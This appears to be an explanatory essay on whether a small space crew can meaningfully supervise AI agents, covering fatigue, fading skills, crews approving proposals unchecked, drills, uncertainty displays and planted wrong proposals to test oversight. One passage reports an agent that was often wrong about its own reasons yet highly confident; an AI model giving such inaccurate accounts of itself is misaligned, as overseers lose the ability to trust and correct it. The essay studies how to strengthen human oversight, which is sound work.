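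Their review of the research also found that fatigue harms simple tasks more than complex ones. Complex work seems to keep people alert. If so, watching an uneventful screen is one of the worst jobs to give a tired astronaut, and it would be better to let her sleep until an alert wakes her for a real problem.

Skills also fade between training and use, and each member of a small crew has to cover many specialities. If each of Mission Control's 22 specialities needed a main supervisor and a backup aboard, each of four crew members would have to cover 11. A more realistic aim than expertise is for each of them to know which state is safe, how to reach it, and how to find out more from there.

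### Could supervision become a formality?

A sceptic could conclude that the crew's control would soon be mostly nominal, because they would approve whatever the agent proposed and not know what to do when it failed. This could be worse than having no supervisor if designers relied on the crew and left out other protections.

The experiments partly support the sceptic. Participants in the checklist study only had to check answers, but they still missed 11 of 24 errors with either display. They took nearly four minutes over each answer. At that rate, 30 requests a day would take almost two hours, about half the time a crew of four has for looking after a whole base. Tired people with other work would probably approve requests without checking them.

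Airline pilots rehearse failures in simulators to deal with this problem, and a crew could do the same with a simulated copy of each agent. An hour's drill every three months in each of 11 specialities would take each person about 50 minutes a week, which seems manageable. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis gave people this kind of practice with failures, so their results may underestimate how well a trained crew would perform. They also do not show how much drills would help, or how often a crew on a long mission would need them.

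Researchers have tested a second reply, that agents should state how uncertain they are. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Daphne sometimes gave likelihoods in words and sometimes as numbers with detailed reasons. People did much worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the numbers and reasons helped most in those cases. Because Daphne gave the numbers and reasons together, the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

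The agent's stated confidence also has to be accurate. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that his agent was wrong about its own reasons around a tenth of the time, and very confident about them. A crew would find it hard to detect overconfidence from experience. Suppose an agent gives each diagnosis a 90% chance of being correct, but only 70% are. In a set of ten diagnoses, it would still have about a 15% chance of getting at least nine right, and a crew might not see ten serious faults in the whole mission. Engineers would have to check the agent's confidence on many simulated faults before launch.

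Rehearsing a change in simulation would help with the fourth step, predicting side effects. Experts on Earth have a good record with this method. Apollo 14 engineers, for example, used it to find a fatal flaw in their first fix. In the Neptune study, operators found simulated outcomes useful, but the study did not test whether they made better decisions. None of this evidence shows how well a crew would rehearse a change by themselves during an emergency, with a simulator that might contain the same mistaken assumptions as the agent.

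Designers could also leave certain choices to people. An agent could analyse a fault and list the options, and the crew could pick one. The meta-analysis suggests that this would keep the crew better prepared for a failure, though the evidence is indirect and routine work would be slower. It would make sense for rare, important decisions but would be a nuisance for the hundreds of small ones an agent makes every day.

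Whatever the designers choose, they can measure whether the supervision works. In training, and occasionally during the mission, the software could insert a deliberately wrong proposal, blocked from taking effect, and record whether the crew caught it. If they catch about half, as the participants in the checklist study did, the ship needs some other protection against the wrong proposals they approve.
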